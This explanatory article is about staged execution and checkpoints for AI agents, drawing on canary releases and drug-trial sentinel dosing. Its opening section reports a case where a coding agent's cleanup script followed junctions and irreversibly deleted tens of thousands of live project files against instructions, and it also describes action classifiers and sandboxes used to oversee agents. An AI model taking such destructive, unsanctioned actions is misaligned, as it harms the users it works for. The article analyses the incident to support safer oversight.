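# Running AI agents' plans in stages, with checkpoints where they can be stopped

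## What it means to run an agent's plan in stages

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools to take actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages and buying things. Someone who gives an agent a long task can let it work to the end without pausing or have it work in stages. After each stage, the agent pauses while a person or a program reviews what has happened so far and decides whether to stop it. Engineers releasing software and doctors running clinical trials worked in stages long before AI agents existed.

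In September 2026 a developer reported losing about 48,000 working files to a single uninterrupted run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developer's Reddit post has since been deleted, and the story survives through press reports such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent's instructions were to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies where the agent applied and tested its fixes.

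Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows pointers that look like ordinary folders but open a folder elsewhere on the disk. These junctions led into the live project. A safe cleanup would have removed only the junctions, but the agent's script left them in place, followed them and deleted what it found in the live project.

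The script ran for 103 seconds and, according to its log, deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and, by the developer's reckoning, 48,218 to the live project. It also deleted files from the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. Only after the script had finished did the agent send a message addressing the developer by name, telling them to stop and read it and that it had broken something.

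If the script had paused after removing one junction, it would have deleted about 79 live files, based on the average across all 614 junctions. The true figure could be far higher or lower, since folders differ in size. A look at the live folder would have shown that files were missing. The log also contained a clue, because removing a junction, which has no files of its own, should not increase the count of deleted files. The mirror would have seemed fine, since files were disappearing from it as planned. A pause would probably have exposed the fault, but only if someone's check included the live project.

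### The terms

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into real actions. Developers can also add approval points there.

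An *action* is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. One action can have many effects. In the September cleanup, a single script made 55,550 deletions, so a person approving every command would have seen only one request. To stage a job like that, someone has to tell the agent to write the script so that it can run on one folder first, because pausing between commands isn't enough.

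*Batch execution* means carrying out all the actions of a task in one run, with review only before or after. A *stage* is a group of actions carried out together between two checkpoints. A *checkpoint* is a point where execution waits until a person, a monitor or a rule determines whether it continues. (Programmers also use the word for a saved copy of a program's state.) A *monitor* is an automated system that scores or evaluates the agent's actions while it works. A *reviewer* is a person who decides at a checkpoint whether execution continues.

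A *halt* is a decision, made at a checkpoint or between two of them, that prevents any further action from taking effect. Refusing a single action is weaker, because the run continues and the agent will usually try another way to do the job.

### Before, during and after

People often say that a human "reviewed" an agent's work without saying when, and the timing decides what the review can catch.

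When a user approves a plan before it runs, they are approving what the agent intends to do. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files, explores, and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the project until the user accepts. Planning ends there, and if the user chooses the option to proceed without routine prompts, the agent runs the rest of the work as a single batch.

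When review comes afterwards, the user checks the results. Claude Code also has a mode for this, in which the agent edits files freely and the user goes through the changes later. This is sensible when rollback (returning to the state before the work began) is easy, as it usually is for ordinary code edits under version control.

A check during execution can use evidence from real actions while most of the actions are still to come, which neither review of the plan nor review of the result can do. In the September case, a plan reading "delete the old mirror, build a new one" would have deserved approval, because the fault lay in what one script did on that particular disk. Review of the result found the damage at once, but too late to prevent any of it.

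Other protections are worth having besides a mid-run check. A reviewer who knew about junctions and read the script line by line might have caught the error before it ran. According to InternetUA, the most common reaction on Reddit was that the developer should have kept a copy on a remote server, which would have turned the disaster into a few hours of tedious recovery work. Stages matter most when such protections are missing or when an action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo it. For example, even good backups can't undo a sent email.

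### Two kinds of task

How much an early check can reveal depends on how the later actions resemble the earlier ones.

Some tasks repeat one action over many items, such as deleting 614 old folders, sending a notice to 5,000 customers, or converting every record in a database to a new format. In these tasks, the first few results are a sample of the rest. If the conversion garbles three of the first ten records, it will very likely garble many of the next ten thousand, and a person who checks after the first ten can find this out before the rest are converted. Software companies use the same logic when they release an update to a small group of users first, a practice called a canary release. This works only if the early items are representative of the rest. If the script had begun with a handful of mirror folders that contained no junctions, the first stage would have passed and the loss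 would still have happened.

Other tasks are plans in which each step differs from the last and builds on it. An agent might research suppliers, choose one, negotiate a price and place an order. Because the steps differ, a flawless first step is weak evidence that the fourth will go well. But an early mistake can affect the steps that follow. An agent that misreads the required quantity in step one can carry out every later step perfectly and still order the wrong amount. Reid and colleagues count long-horizon planning among the areas where agents struggle most, partly because there is nothing to check a plan against and partly because "early errors compound over every subsequent step".

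When an agent repeats one action across many items, the main decisions are how many items to try first and how long to watch them. In a multi-step plan, the main decision is where to put checkpoints, based on which steps the most later work depends on and which steps can't be undone.

Many real tasks contain both kinds, and the September job did. The eleven repair jobs differed from one another, so ten successes gave no grounds for confidence about the eleventh. But the cleanup within the eleventh repeated one operation on 614 similar pointers, so a trial on one of them would have been informative.

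### What agent products do by default in late 2026

The makers of the leading products document when their agents stop to ask the user, and this varies more by type of product than by company.

Claude Code has moved furthest from asking for approval at each step. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an optional "auto mode" in March 2026, the product asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* records that by September auto mode was the default on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. By late November, it was the default on every plan in the newest versions for the terminal and the VS Code editor. Scripted runs with nobody at the keyboard, however, default to Manual mode, and the software refuses any action that would need approval unless the user has arranged for that approval in advance.

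In auto mode the agent reads files and edits those in its working folder with almost no review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one before it runs. Anthropic lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default, including deployments to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. If there is no user to prompt, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with the task. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

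The classifier is a monitor in the sense defined above, but it mostly assesses actions before they run. When Claude Code itself sends the classifier a request, it includes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but removes the results of earlier actions, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence its decision. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the classifier judges what a command appears likely to do with little information about what the previous command did. When an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, the classifier also examines the subagent's finished work before the main agent reads its report, which is closer to a checkpoint between stages.

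OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent edits files and runs commands freely inside the project folder, but asks the user before it works outside the folder or uses the network. Git's history folder is read-only even inside the sandbox. Users can hand approvals to an automatic reviewer, but it reviews only requests to cross the boundary, and in September OpenAI still recommended starting with user approval for most tasks. A sandbox like this might have contained the September cleanup if the mirror had been inside it and the live project outside. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer.

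Agents that act on the outside world ask for approval more often. Mistral's Work agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. In the agents that companies build inside ChatGPT, any action that writes data requires human approval by default, though the builder can change this. For its browsing agent, OpenAI describes confirmations before high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites. OpenAI's newer personal agents, called dots, keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what the agent may do alone and can pause it at any time. When dots gained the ability to shop in November, OpenAI had the user approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI does not expect to keep this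 arrangement and wants users to delegate more over time, Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Where ChatGPT connects to other apps, users can already loosen the checks by choosing to allow one action, allow low-risk actions in future or, on some personal accounts, "always allow".

Nearly all of these designs decide when to stop the agent based on the type of its next action or where that action would take effect. They seldom consider how much an action would affect or how earlier actions turned out. Inside the Codex sandbox, a command can run without a prompt whether it deletes one file or ten thousand. A user who wants the agent to pause for review after five actions has to ask for that. In Claude Code, the user can set such a condition in a plain sentence, for example by telling the agent to wait for review before deploying, and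 the classifier then blocks deployment until the user lifts the condition. But Anthropic warns that the condition can be lost in a long session, when the software condenses older messages to save space, and recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### The case for one run and the case for stages

Batch execution is faster and frees the person to do other things, which for many users is the reason to have an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that under constant approvals "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Some work is also safer to finish than to interrupt, since a database halfway through a change of format may be unusable.

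When software asks for approval too often, some people approve without reading. Others, as Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement, switch the permission checks off altogether, which leaves them with less protection than a few well-placed checks would have given them. Even automatic checks have drawbacks, since each separate call to Claude Code's classifier delays the action, and on some accounts the user pays for the call.

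Most checks also reveal no problems. Ten of the eleven September jobs needed no intervention, and pausing those ten would only have confirmed that all was well.

Speed is also the first reason to run a plan in stages. The cleanup script deleted roughly 500 files a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to understand what was happening and stop it in time to save much. A person could only intervene if the run paused and waited for them. Stages limit exposure, the number of items the agent acts on before someone notices a fault and stops the run. They also supply information that did not exist when the user approved the plan. The developer had given careful instructions and the agent had a clean record of ten jobs, but neither had seen that script run on that disk. Running it on one junction first would have shown them what it did.

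Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different checks. Pausing before a harmless, easily reversed edit takes someone's attention and prevents almost no harm. A pause after the first of 614 deletions would have taken perhaps a minute and, by the developer's figures, might have saved more than 48,000 files. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much of a burden it adds. The burden is the time the run spends waiting, the reviewer's attention, and the occasional false alarm that halts a run that would have gone well. The harm prevented depends on how likely a fault is, whether the check can detect it, and how much of the harm is still to come at that point.

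## Repeated actions: how many to try first and how long to wait

Suppose a company wants an agent to convert 10,000 customer records to a new format. The agent writes a script that converts one record, then runs it on 10 records, another 100, another 1,000, and finally the remaining 8,890. After each of the first three stages, the run pauses while someone checks the results.

Now suppose the script has a fault that damages a share q of the records. It might garble every record with two phone numbers, for example, and one customer in five might have two. Assume for the moment that the records come up in random order and that the person checking recognises every damaged one. Each record then has a probability of 1 − q of coming through intact. All of the first n records come through intact with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that the fault shows up somewhere among them is

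1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is 20%, the first ten records reveal the fault 89% of the time, and about two of them are damaged. A single uninterrupted run would damage 2,000. A fault that hits 1% of records usually doesn't show up in the first ten, but the first 110 reveal it 67% of the time. If the fault hits one record in 10,000, even the first 1,110 reveal it only about 10% of the time.

| Share of records the fault damages | Damaged in one uninterrupted run | Chance of seeing it in the first 10 | In the first 110 | In the first 1,110 | Average damaged when run in stages |
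|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.6% | 67% | over 99.9% | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 10.4% | 67% | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.5% | 0.9 |

The last column includes the runs in which no check catches the fault. Its values barely change across the first three rows, although the fault becomes 200 times rarer. This is because a big stage starts only after checks on the smaller ones have found no fault, which seldom happens when the fault is common.

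In the bottom row, the stages only cut the average loss from 1 record to 0.9. That hardly matters if the damage is a misspelled street, but if the script sends one customer's medical history to a stranger, the stages will fail to prevent it about nine times in ten. Small stages protect well against common faults but hardly at all against rare severe ones, for which the company needs a safeguard that works on every record, such as a backup, a validity test before the script saves its changes, or an approval gate on the few actions that could do serious harm.

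### What a clean stage leaves possible

If the first 110 records come through without a fault, the script's true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/110, or about 2.7%. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which says that after n trials with no failures, a true failure rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. The usual derivation finds the fault rate q at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, and for small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n.

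The company therefore learns very little from ten clean records. The rule puts the limit at 30%, though the exact figure is 26% because the approximation is rough for small n. The limit falls to 2.7% after 110 clean records and to 0.27% after 1,110.

The stages can grow while the worst plausible loss stays roughly level, because the evidence grows at about the same pace. Multiplying each limit by the size of the next stage gives a worst plausible loss of 26 records in the stage of 100, 27 in the stage of 1,000 and 24 in the final 8,890. In general, if the next stage is k times the number of records already cleared, the worst plausible loss in it is about 3k records.

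A more cautious company could double the running total each time, to 20, 40, 80 and so on. That would limit the worst plausible loss to about three records a stage, but take ten checks instead of three. Equal stages of ten would take 999 checks, nearly all of them wasted, because after 5,000 clean records the worst plausible loss in the next ten is less than a hundredth of a record. Growing stages also need few extra checks for larger jobs. If the running total grew tenfold each time, a million records would take five checks.

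All of this holds only while the action stays the same. If a check finds a fault and the agent rewrites the script, the count of clean results should go back to zero and the stage size to its starting value, because the earlier results came from a different script. The arithmetic is also less exact when an agent reads and edits each record itself instead of running a fixed script, because its behaviour can vary from one record to the next.

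### When the check misses damage

Real checks miss some damaged records. If a check recognises a damaged record with probability d, it detects the fault at a rate of q × d, and the chance of catching it among n records falls to 1 − (1 − qd)^n. For example, a hurried reviewer who recognises one damaged record in ten would catch the 20% fault in the first stage 18% of the time instead of 89%, and the average loss would rise from 4 records to 40. The limit given by the rule of three also rises, to 3/(nd). If this reviewer notices no fault in 1,110 records, the fault rate could still be 2.7%, which would damage about 240 of the remaining records.

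Reviewers also tend to check only part of a large stage. Someone who checks all of the first 10 records, 20 of the next 100, and 20 of the next 1,000 has checked 50 records, so the formula should use 50. Even if all 50 are clean, the fault rate could be as high as about 6%, which could mean more than 500 damaged records in the final stage.

Blind spots are worse than random misses because fixing them requires a different check. If the reviewer confirms that every record opens but never compares the phone numbers with the originals, d is zero for the phone-number fault, and no number of stages will reveal it. The September cleanup would have had this problem if someone had checked only the mirror, where everything was going to plan.

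Checks can also flag healthy records by mistake. If a check wrongly flags 1% of them and any flag halts the run, then by the same formula about two-thirds of faultless runs will halt by the second check and practically all by the third. Halting at a single flag is workable for ten records, but for a thousand the company needs either a more accurate check or a threshold for how many flags halt the run. Formal sequential tests can set that threshold.

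### First stages that mislead

The calculations so far assumed random order, but scripts usually work through a list in the order they find it. Suppose the 2,000 customers with two phone numbers all came from a firm the company bought last year, so their records are at the end of the list. The fault still damages 20% of the total, but none of the first 1,110 records has two phone numbers, so all three checks pass and the last stage damages all 2,000. Shuffling the list first would restore the 89% chance of catching the fault in the first ten records.

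An agent can cause the same problem even if the list doesn't. If it leaves the records it finds awkward until the end, the early stages will make the job look cleaner than it is.

A random sample protects well against differences nobody has thought of, but it often misses small groups. If 100 of the 10,000 customers live abroad and the script ruins every foreign address, ten random records include a foreign one less than 10% of the time. A stratified sample, which takes some records from each known group, could include one on purpose and find the fault at once. But someone has to know that the country matters, and ten passes should not be given too much weight, because nine domestic records and one foreign one are little evidence about either group.

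Another approach is to try the hardest cases first, such as the longest records, those with blank fields, or those with names in other alphabets. If a fault damages 1% of all records but 30% of the 200 that an experienced employee would call awkward, a trial on ten random records will reveal it about 10% of the time, and a trial on ten awkward ones about 97% of the time. However, failures among hard cases overstate how often the script will fail on ordinary ones, so the company may halt a run that needed only a small exception. Damaging hard cases can also do the most harm, since the customer with the most complicated record may well be the biggest, so it is better to try the script on copies of those records.

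These methods combine easily. For the 10,000 records, a sensible first stage would be ten that someone picked by hand, including several hard ones and at least one from each known group. Later stages can be chosen at random, and only the randomly chosen records should be counted when applying the rule of three.

Some faults appear only at scale, so no small sample will reveal them. A script may convert 100 records without trouble, then fill a disk or hit another system's request limit when run on the full set. A full run can also last long enough for an agent to lose the user's original instructions. One user's OpenClaw agent behaved well on a small test inbox but went wrong on the full one.

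Small harms can also pass every check individually and still add up. Suppose the script wrongly credits each customer $2, and the check flags only credits above $5. Every record passes, but the first stage gives away $20 and the whole run gives away $20,000. To catch this, the check has to cover running totals as well as single records.

### How long to wait: the lesson of TGN1412

A damaged record can also look fine for a while. If the script shifts each customer's billing date, nobody may notice until the next invoices go out. In the formula, d starts at zero and rises only when symptoms appear. A check before then will find nothing, whether it covers ten records or a thousand. In one failure at Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the problem appeared only after the checks had passed.

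A short wait is especially dangerous when each stage is larger than the last. If a fault takes a week to show and the agent moves to the next stage every day, it will have converted all 10,000 records by the fourth day, and the pauses will not have limited the damage.

Drug researchers learned this from the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. On 13 March 2006, in London, six healthy men were given the drug and two were given a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) reports that the infusions were given ten minutes apart. Five of the six men who received the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six were critically ill with failing lungs and kidneys, though all survived.

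The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Even if the first volunteer was the quickest to react, his headache came at 8:50, when five of the six men had already received the drug. If symptoms take a time T to appear and a new person starts after each wait w, about T/w more people will start before the first one falls ill. In this trial T/w was between five and nine, and only seven people were left to treat after the first. To limit the exposure to one person, w has to be longer than T.

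The ten-minute interval wasn't chosen with safety in mind. The volunteers' information sheet said the timing was staggered for "practical reasons". The trial's planners had foreseen that this kind of immune reaction was possible and rated the risk as low. Yet the Royal Statistical Society found that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the speed of dosing. Its working party recommended that every such trial set and justify a "proper interval", long enough for problems to emerge before the next person receives the drug. It saw no compelling reason to treat people together other than speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements.

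Waiting ninety minutes would have revealed a headache, which people on a placebo also get. The fall in blood pressure, which was much harder to explain away, came about four hours after infusion. The trial's own blood tests would not have helped by then. Suntharalingam and colleagues report that an outside laboratory analysed samples from the eight-hour mark, and the results were not available during the emergency. A wait therefore has to cover both the time until the harm produces a recognisable sign and the time until that sign reaches the person deciding. The Royal Statistical Society accordingly wanted protocols to specify when laboratory results would come back as well as when staff would take the samples.

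The order of treatment can reduce the time spent waiting. The working party compared two ways of giving six people the drug and six a placebo. Treating all twelve one at a time takes eleven waits. Treating them in pairs, with one person on the drug and the other on the placebo, takes five, and no two people receive the drug together.

### A first volunteer, and a reaction on the fifth day

A British government expert group, led by Gordon Duff, reached a similar view after TGN1412. For novel and potentially riskier drugs, it recommended giving the first dose to only one person and waiting long enough for a reaction before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). Researchers call this sentinel dosing, and it is the smallest possible first stage. It guards against reactions that affect nearly everyone, as TGN1412's did, but one healthy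 sentinel shows little about how often a drug does harm.

Ten years later, a trial in Rennes, France, used sentinels in its single-dose part but not in its repeated-dose part. The French firm Biotrial ran the trial to test BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) «Inhibiteurs de la FAAH»* (2016), by a committee that France's medicines agency, ANSM, set up to investigate, describes the design. In the single-dose part, two people in each group of eight, one on the drug and one on placebo, took their dose before the other six. In the repeated-dose part, each group took the drug daily for ten days, and everyone in a group started together.

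Four repeated-dose groups completed their doses. The fifth, on 50 mg a day, began on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer went into hospital and later died. The other five on the drug received a sixth dose the next morning. They also went to hospital over the following days, four of them with symptoms.

Giving one sentinel volunteer a short head start would have been ample for TGN1412 but would have done little here. If the sentinel had begun a day before the others and fallen ill on the same schedule, the others would already have taken four doses each. Sparing them the drug altogether would have required a head start of five days, or longer if the sentinel had been one of the volunteers who developed symptoms later than the first man or not at all.

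The trial's earlier stages gave false reassurance because they had not tested the treatment that the 50 mg group would get. Before that group started, 84 people had taken the drug without a serious adverse event. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at under 4%, but five of the next six people fell ill. The rule is sound, but its limit applied only to the treatments the 84 had received, which were single doses or lower daily ones. By the evening of 10 January, the first patient had taken 250 mg in all, more than any earlier volunteer had taken in so few days.

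Converting more records repeats the same action, so a clean history justifies a bigger stage. Drug trials are different because raising a dose changes the action, and the danger can rise faster than the dose. ANSM's committee criticised the trial for going from 20 mg to 50 mg, a factor of 2.5, when the early and much safer steps had only doubled the dose. The committee thought common sense called for the opposite. Later increases should also be smaller in an agent's task whenever scale changes the conditions, for instance by putting a heavier load on a shared system.

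*Enquête sur des incidents graves*, the official inquiry by d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), found that the decision to go to 50 mg was also based on incomplete evidence. Nineteen days had passed since the previous group finished. That wait should have produced measurements of how the group's bodies had absorbed and cleared the drug, but those measurements were not available when the decision was made.

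By the morning of the sixth dose, the first patient had been in hospital for more than ten hours. Biotrial's staff gave the others the drug at the usual time without asking how he was. Had they asked, they would have learned that his condition had worsened in the early hours. ANSM's committee inferred that Biotrial had not thought a link with the drug possible, but d'Autume and Duhamel found that Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when the man was admitted. Their account deserves more weight here because they were investigating the firm's conduct, while the committee was mainly studying the drug. Once a first stage has produced a warning, the next stage should wait until someone has found out what it means.

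The protocol gave the staff little guidance on when to stop. It called for stopping if half the group had severe reactions, but according to the inquiry it set no conditions for halting within a group. Yet d'Autume and Duhamel also concluded that the design, including its limited use of sentinels, broke no established rule.

The Rennes trial prompted European regulators to tighten their guidance, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017), and the revision took effect in February 2018. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now expects sentinel dosing in repeated-dose groups as well as single-dose ones, unless the researchers can justify omitting it. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* bases the length of the wait on how the drug behaves in the body and how much remains uncertain, and it requires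 a review of all the sentinels' data before anyone else in the group receives the drug. In healthy volunteers, one serious reaction possibly linked to the drug is enough to stop dosing.

EMA also allows for harm that appears after the waiting period. In its example, a trial requires 48 hours of safety data before raising the dose, and a volunteer has a significant reaction on day seven. Researchers should review the data from all earlier groups each time they decide whether to raise the dose, so the late event can still stop the next increase. Researchers may lengthen a review period if the protocol provides for it, but shortening one before a dose increase requires a formal amendment.

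The equivalent for the customer records is to find out which process will use the converted data first, and to wait until that process has run and someone has seen the result. If the nightly backup reads the records, the wait is one night. If only the monthly invoicing does, the company can avoid waiting a month by producing test invoices for the first ten customers straight away. It should keep checking those ten customers' records after the later stages have begun, because they will be the first to show any damage that takes longer to appear.

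## What staged software releases have prevented and missed

Companies that run large online services change their software hundreds or thousands of times a day, and any change can break something. Many therefore start with a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. Several companies have published counts of the problems their canary releases caught, and some have published detailed accounts of the failures that got through.

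### How a canary release works

Suppose a shop's website runs on 100 servers and its engineers have written a new version of the software. They install it on five servers, called the canary, and leave the old version on the other 95, the control group. Each visitor reaches one of the 100 servers at random. After a while, a person or a program compares the two groups on a few measurements chosen beforehand, such as the share of requests that fail and the time a page takes to load. If the canary does about as well as the control group, the engineers install the new version on more servers. If it clearly does worse, they put the old version back. If the result is unclear, they wait for more data or look into it themselves.

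Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it first to a canary that receives 5% of the traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests. But a 1% failure rate can look like ordinary noise on a graph of the whole service, so the fault becomes obvious only when the monitoring system reports the canary and the control group separately.

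A control group also shows whether the new version caused a rise in failures. If a payment provider has trouble at noon, failures rise in both groups, and the release can continue. Without a control group, an engineer comparing the servers at noon with the same servers at eleven would probably blame the new version. Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky because measurements vary so much over time. After a Monday release, for example, an engineer would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

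Google recommends judging a canary by perhaps a dozen measurements at most, ranked by how closely they track problems that users would notice. Failed requests and slow pages are good choices. Processor use is usually a poor one because it can jump without affecting anyone, and engineers learn to ignore a check that keeps raising false alarms. The measurements also have to fit the length of the trial. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the check uses errors per hour, the canary can fail because of errors that happened before it started.

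Comparing the canary with the control group isn't enough when the two share a resource. A faulty canary that overloads a shared database will also slow the control group, so both will look equally bad. Google therefore advises engineers to check the service against fixed standards too.

### Google's Canary Analysis Service

By 2018, Google had automated this comparison for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system, CAS. A separate release tool applies the change to some machines, then specifies which machines CAS should compare as the canary and control groups, and over what period. CAS needs at least five minutes of data. It runs a set of checks, each of which applies a statistical test to one measurement. It returns PASS if every check passes, FAIL if any check fails, and NONE if it can't get the data it needs. After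 receiving the result, the release tool continues the release, reverses the change or alerts a person.

CAS doesn't give a confidence score because each release tool would then need its own rule for how much confidence is enough, and Google wanted to make that decision in one place.

Most engineers don't have the statistical training to set up such checks, so CAS can choose them automatically and learn which failures are normal for a given system. But if a team keeps retrying a release that CAS has failed, CAS eventually learns to treat the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it. Some teams ignored a FAIL and released broken software. Davidovič and Beyer attribute much of this to mistrust of complex automation, and the developers responded by having CAS explain its verdicts in plain language.

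Google found it hard to measure how much good CAS did, because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been. The developers considered letting through a random share of the releases that failed its checks as an experiment, but so many other things affect the size of an outage that they didn't expect a clear answer. Instead, they read reports of large outages, looking for ones that CAS could have prevented but hadn't, and used those to decide which features to add next.

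Davidovič and Beyer conclude that CAS has "likely prevented hundreds" of outages serious enough to need a formal review, and that teams without it have noticeably more such outages. They don't explain how they arrived at "hundreds". The comparison between teams is also weak evidence, since teams that adopt a safety tool early may be more careful in other ways.

### What other companies have measured

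Microsoft published fuller numbers, also from 2018, in *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a system of the same name that monitors software releases across Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure had more than 300 releases a day, often with several arriving on the same machines, so it was hard to tell which release had caused a failure. Gandalf flags a release as a possible cause when failures start soon after it arrives and occur mainly on the machines that received it. It discounts failures that were already happening before the release. A trained classifier then decides whether to stop the release, based on how many machines and customers the failure affects.

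Gandalf's quick analysis covers the hour before and after each installation and takes about five minutes. A slower analysis covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours. In one case, machines began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after a network software update was installed. Gandalf traced the crashes to that update while it was still in the canary stage, although many other updates were under way on the same machines.

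During 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' work, and 92.4% of its alerts were correct. No bad update of this kind caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf blocked 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached general production. The 99.2% covers only the faults that Gandalf noticed, so it measures how early Gandalf caught them, not how many it missed.

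For the services that manage Azure itself, Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 regional releases and raised 39 alerts, two of them false. It missed two real faults, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty software reported only generic timeouts. So it caught 37 of 39 real faults, or about 95%. Li and colleagues report that it caught 99.8%, but that number appears to be the share of approved releases that were sound, which is bound to be high when most releases are sound.

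Gandalf also cut the time to update the whole fleet by more than half, mainly because teams no longer had to email one another to clear up suspicious alerts and get approval. This before-and-after comparison has the weakness that Google describes, but the change was large. It suggests that automatic checks can save time when they replace slow manual ones, but it doesn't show what happens when checks are added to a process that has none.

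Later stages can also give people another chance to correct a bad decision made at an earlier one. When Gandalf stopped an update to the service that allocates computing resources, the team responsible said from experience that its update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager overrode the halt. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage for the same reason. This time the team investigated, found that its update was the cause, and fixed it before the release reached general production.

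Facebook had a similar experience with configuration, the settings that control how software behaves. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes thousands of engineers changing the site's settings thousands of times a day. According to a summary by BestHub, 16% of the site's high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration. In one case, a canary halted a change that was making logs overflow. In another, an engineer ignored the canary's rejection and the change caused crashes.

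The most recent figures come from CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders. Its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, according to Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. Before the company used canaries, bad releases triggered well over 75% of its outages. Improved checks caught 82% more bad releases in the third quarter than in the second, while the number of canary releases rose by only 28%. These are the company's own counts, and Dauginis and Chen don't say how many of the blocked releases would have caused an outage or how many halts were false alarms. They do report that unreliable measurements caused many unnecessary rollbacks at first.

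They also describe faults that a canary can't detect. If a new version accidentally leaves out a function, the canary produces no measurements for it, so there is nothing to compare. If a new version changes the format of the company's data, the canary may even have fewer errors than the control group, because only the canary can read the new format. CloudKitchens now also monitors its most important business operations from end to end, which shows whether the business still works even when each program looks healthy.

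None of these companies randomly assigned releases to use or skip canaries, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The evidence that canaries catch real faults early is much stronger. Gandalf's results are the best evidence of this because they include false alarms and misses.

### Changes that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike, a security company, released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. But it did not stage the small data files it sent out to help the software spot new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), one such file went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and crashed Windows computers that received it. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

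CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The July file required the software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never needed to read it. CrowdStrike cited those successes as a reason for releasing the July file, along with an automatic validity check, which had also assumed there would be 21 values. As in the Rennes drug trial, the earlier successes came without the condition that later caused harm.

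A canary would very probably have caught this fault. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of routine notification, so releasing the file to a small group and waiting a short time should have been enough. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. It took ten days to bring about 99% of the affected software back online. CrowdStrike now sends these files to a canary group and then to progressively larger ones, with a period of measurement after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

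Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. It released software to its employees first and then to growing shares of its customers, starting with those on free plans. But changes to settings reached the whole network within seconds, according to Cloudflare (2026).

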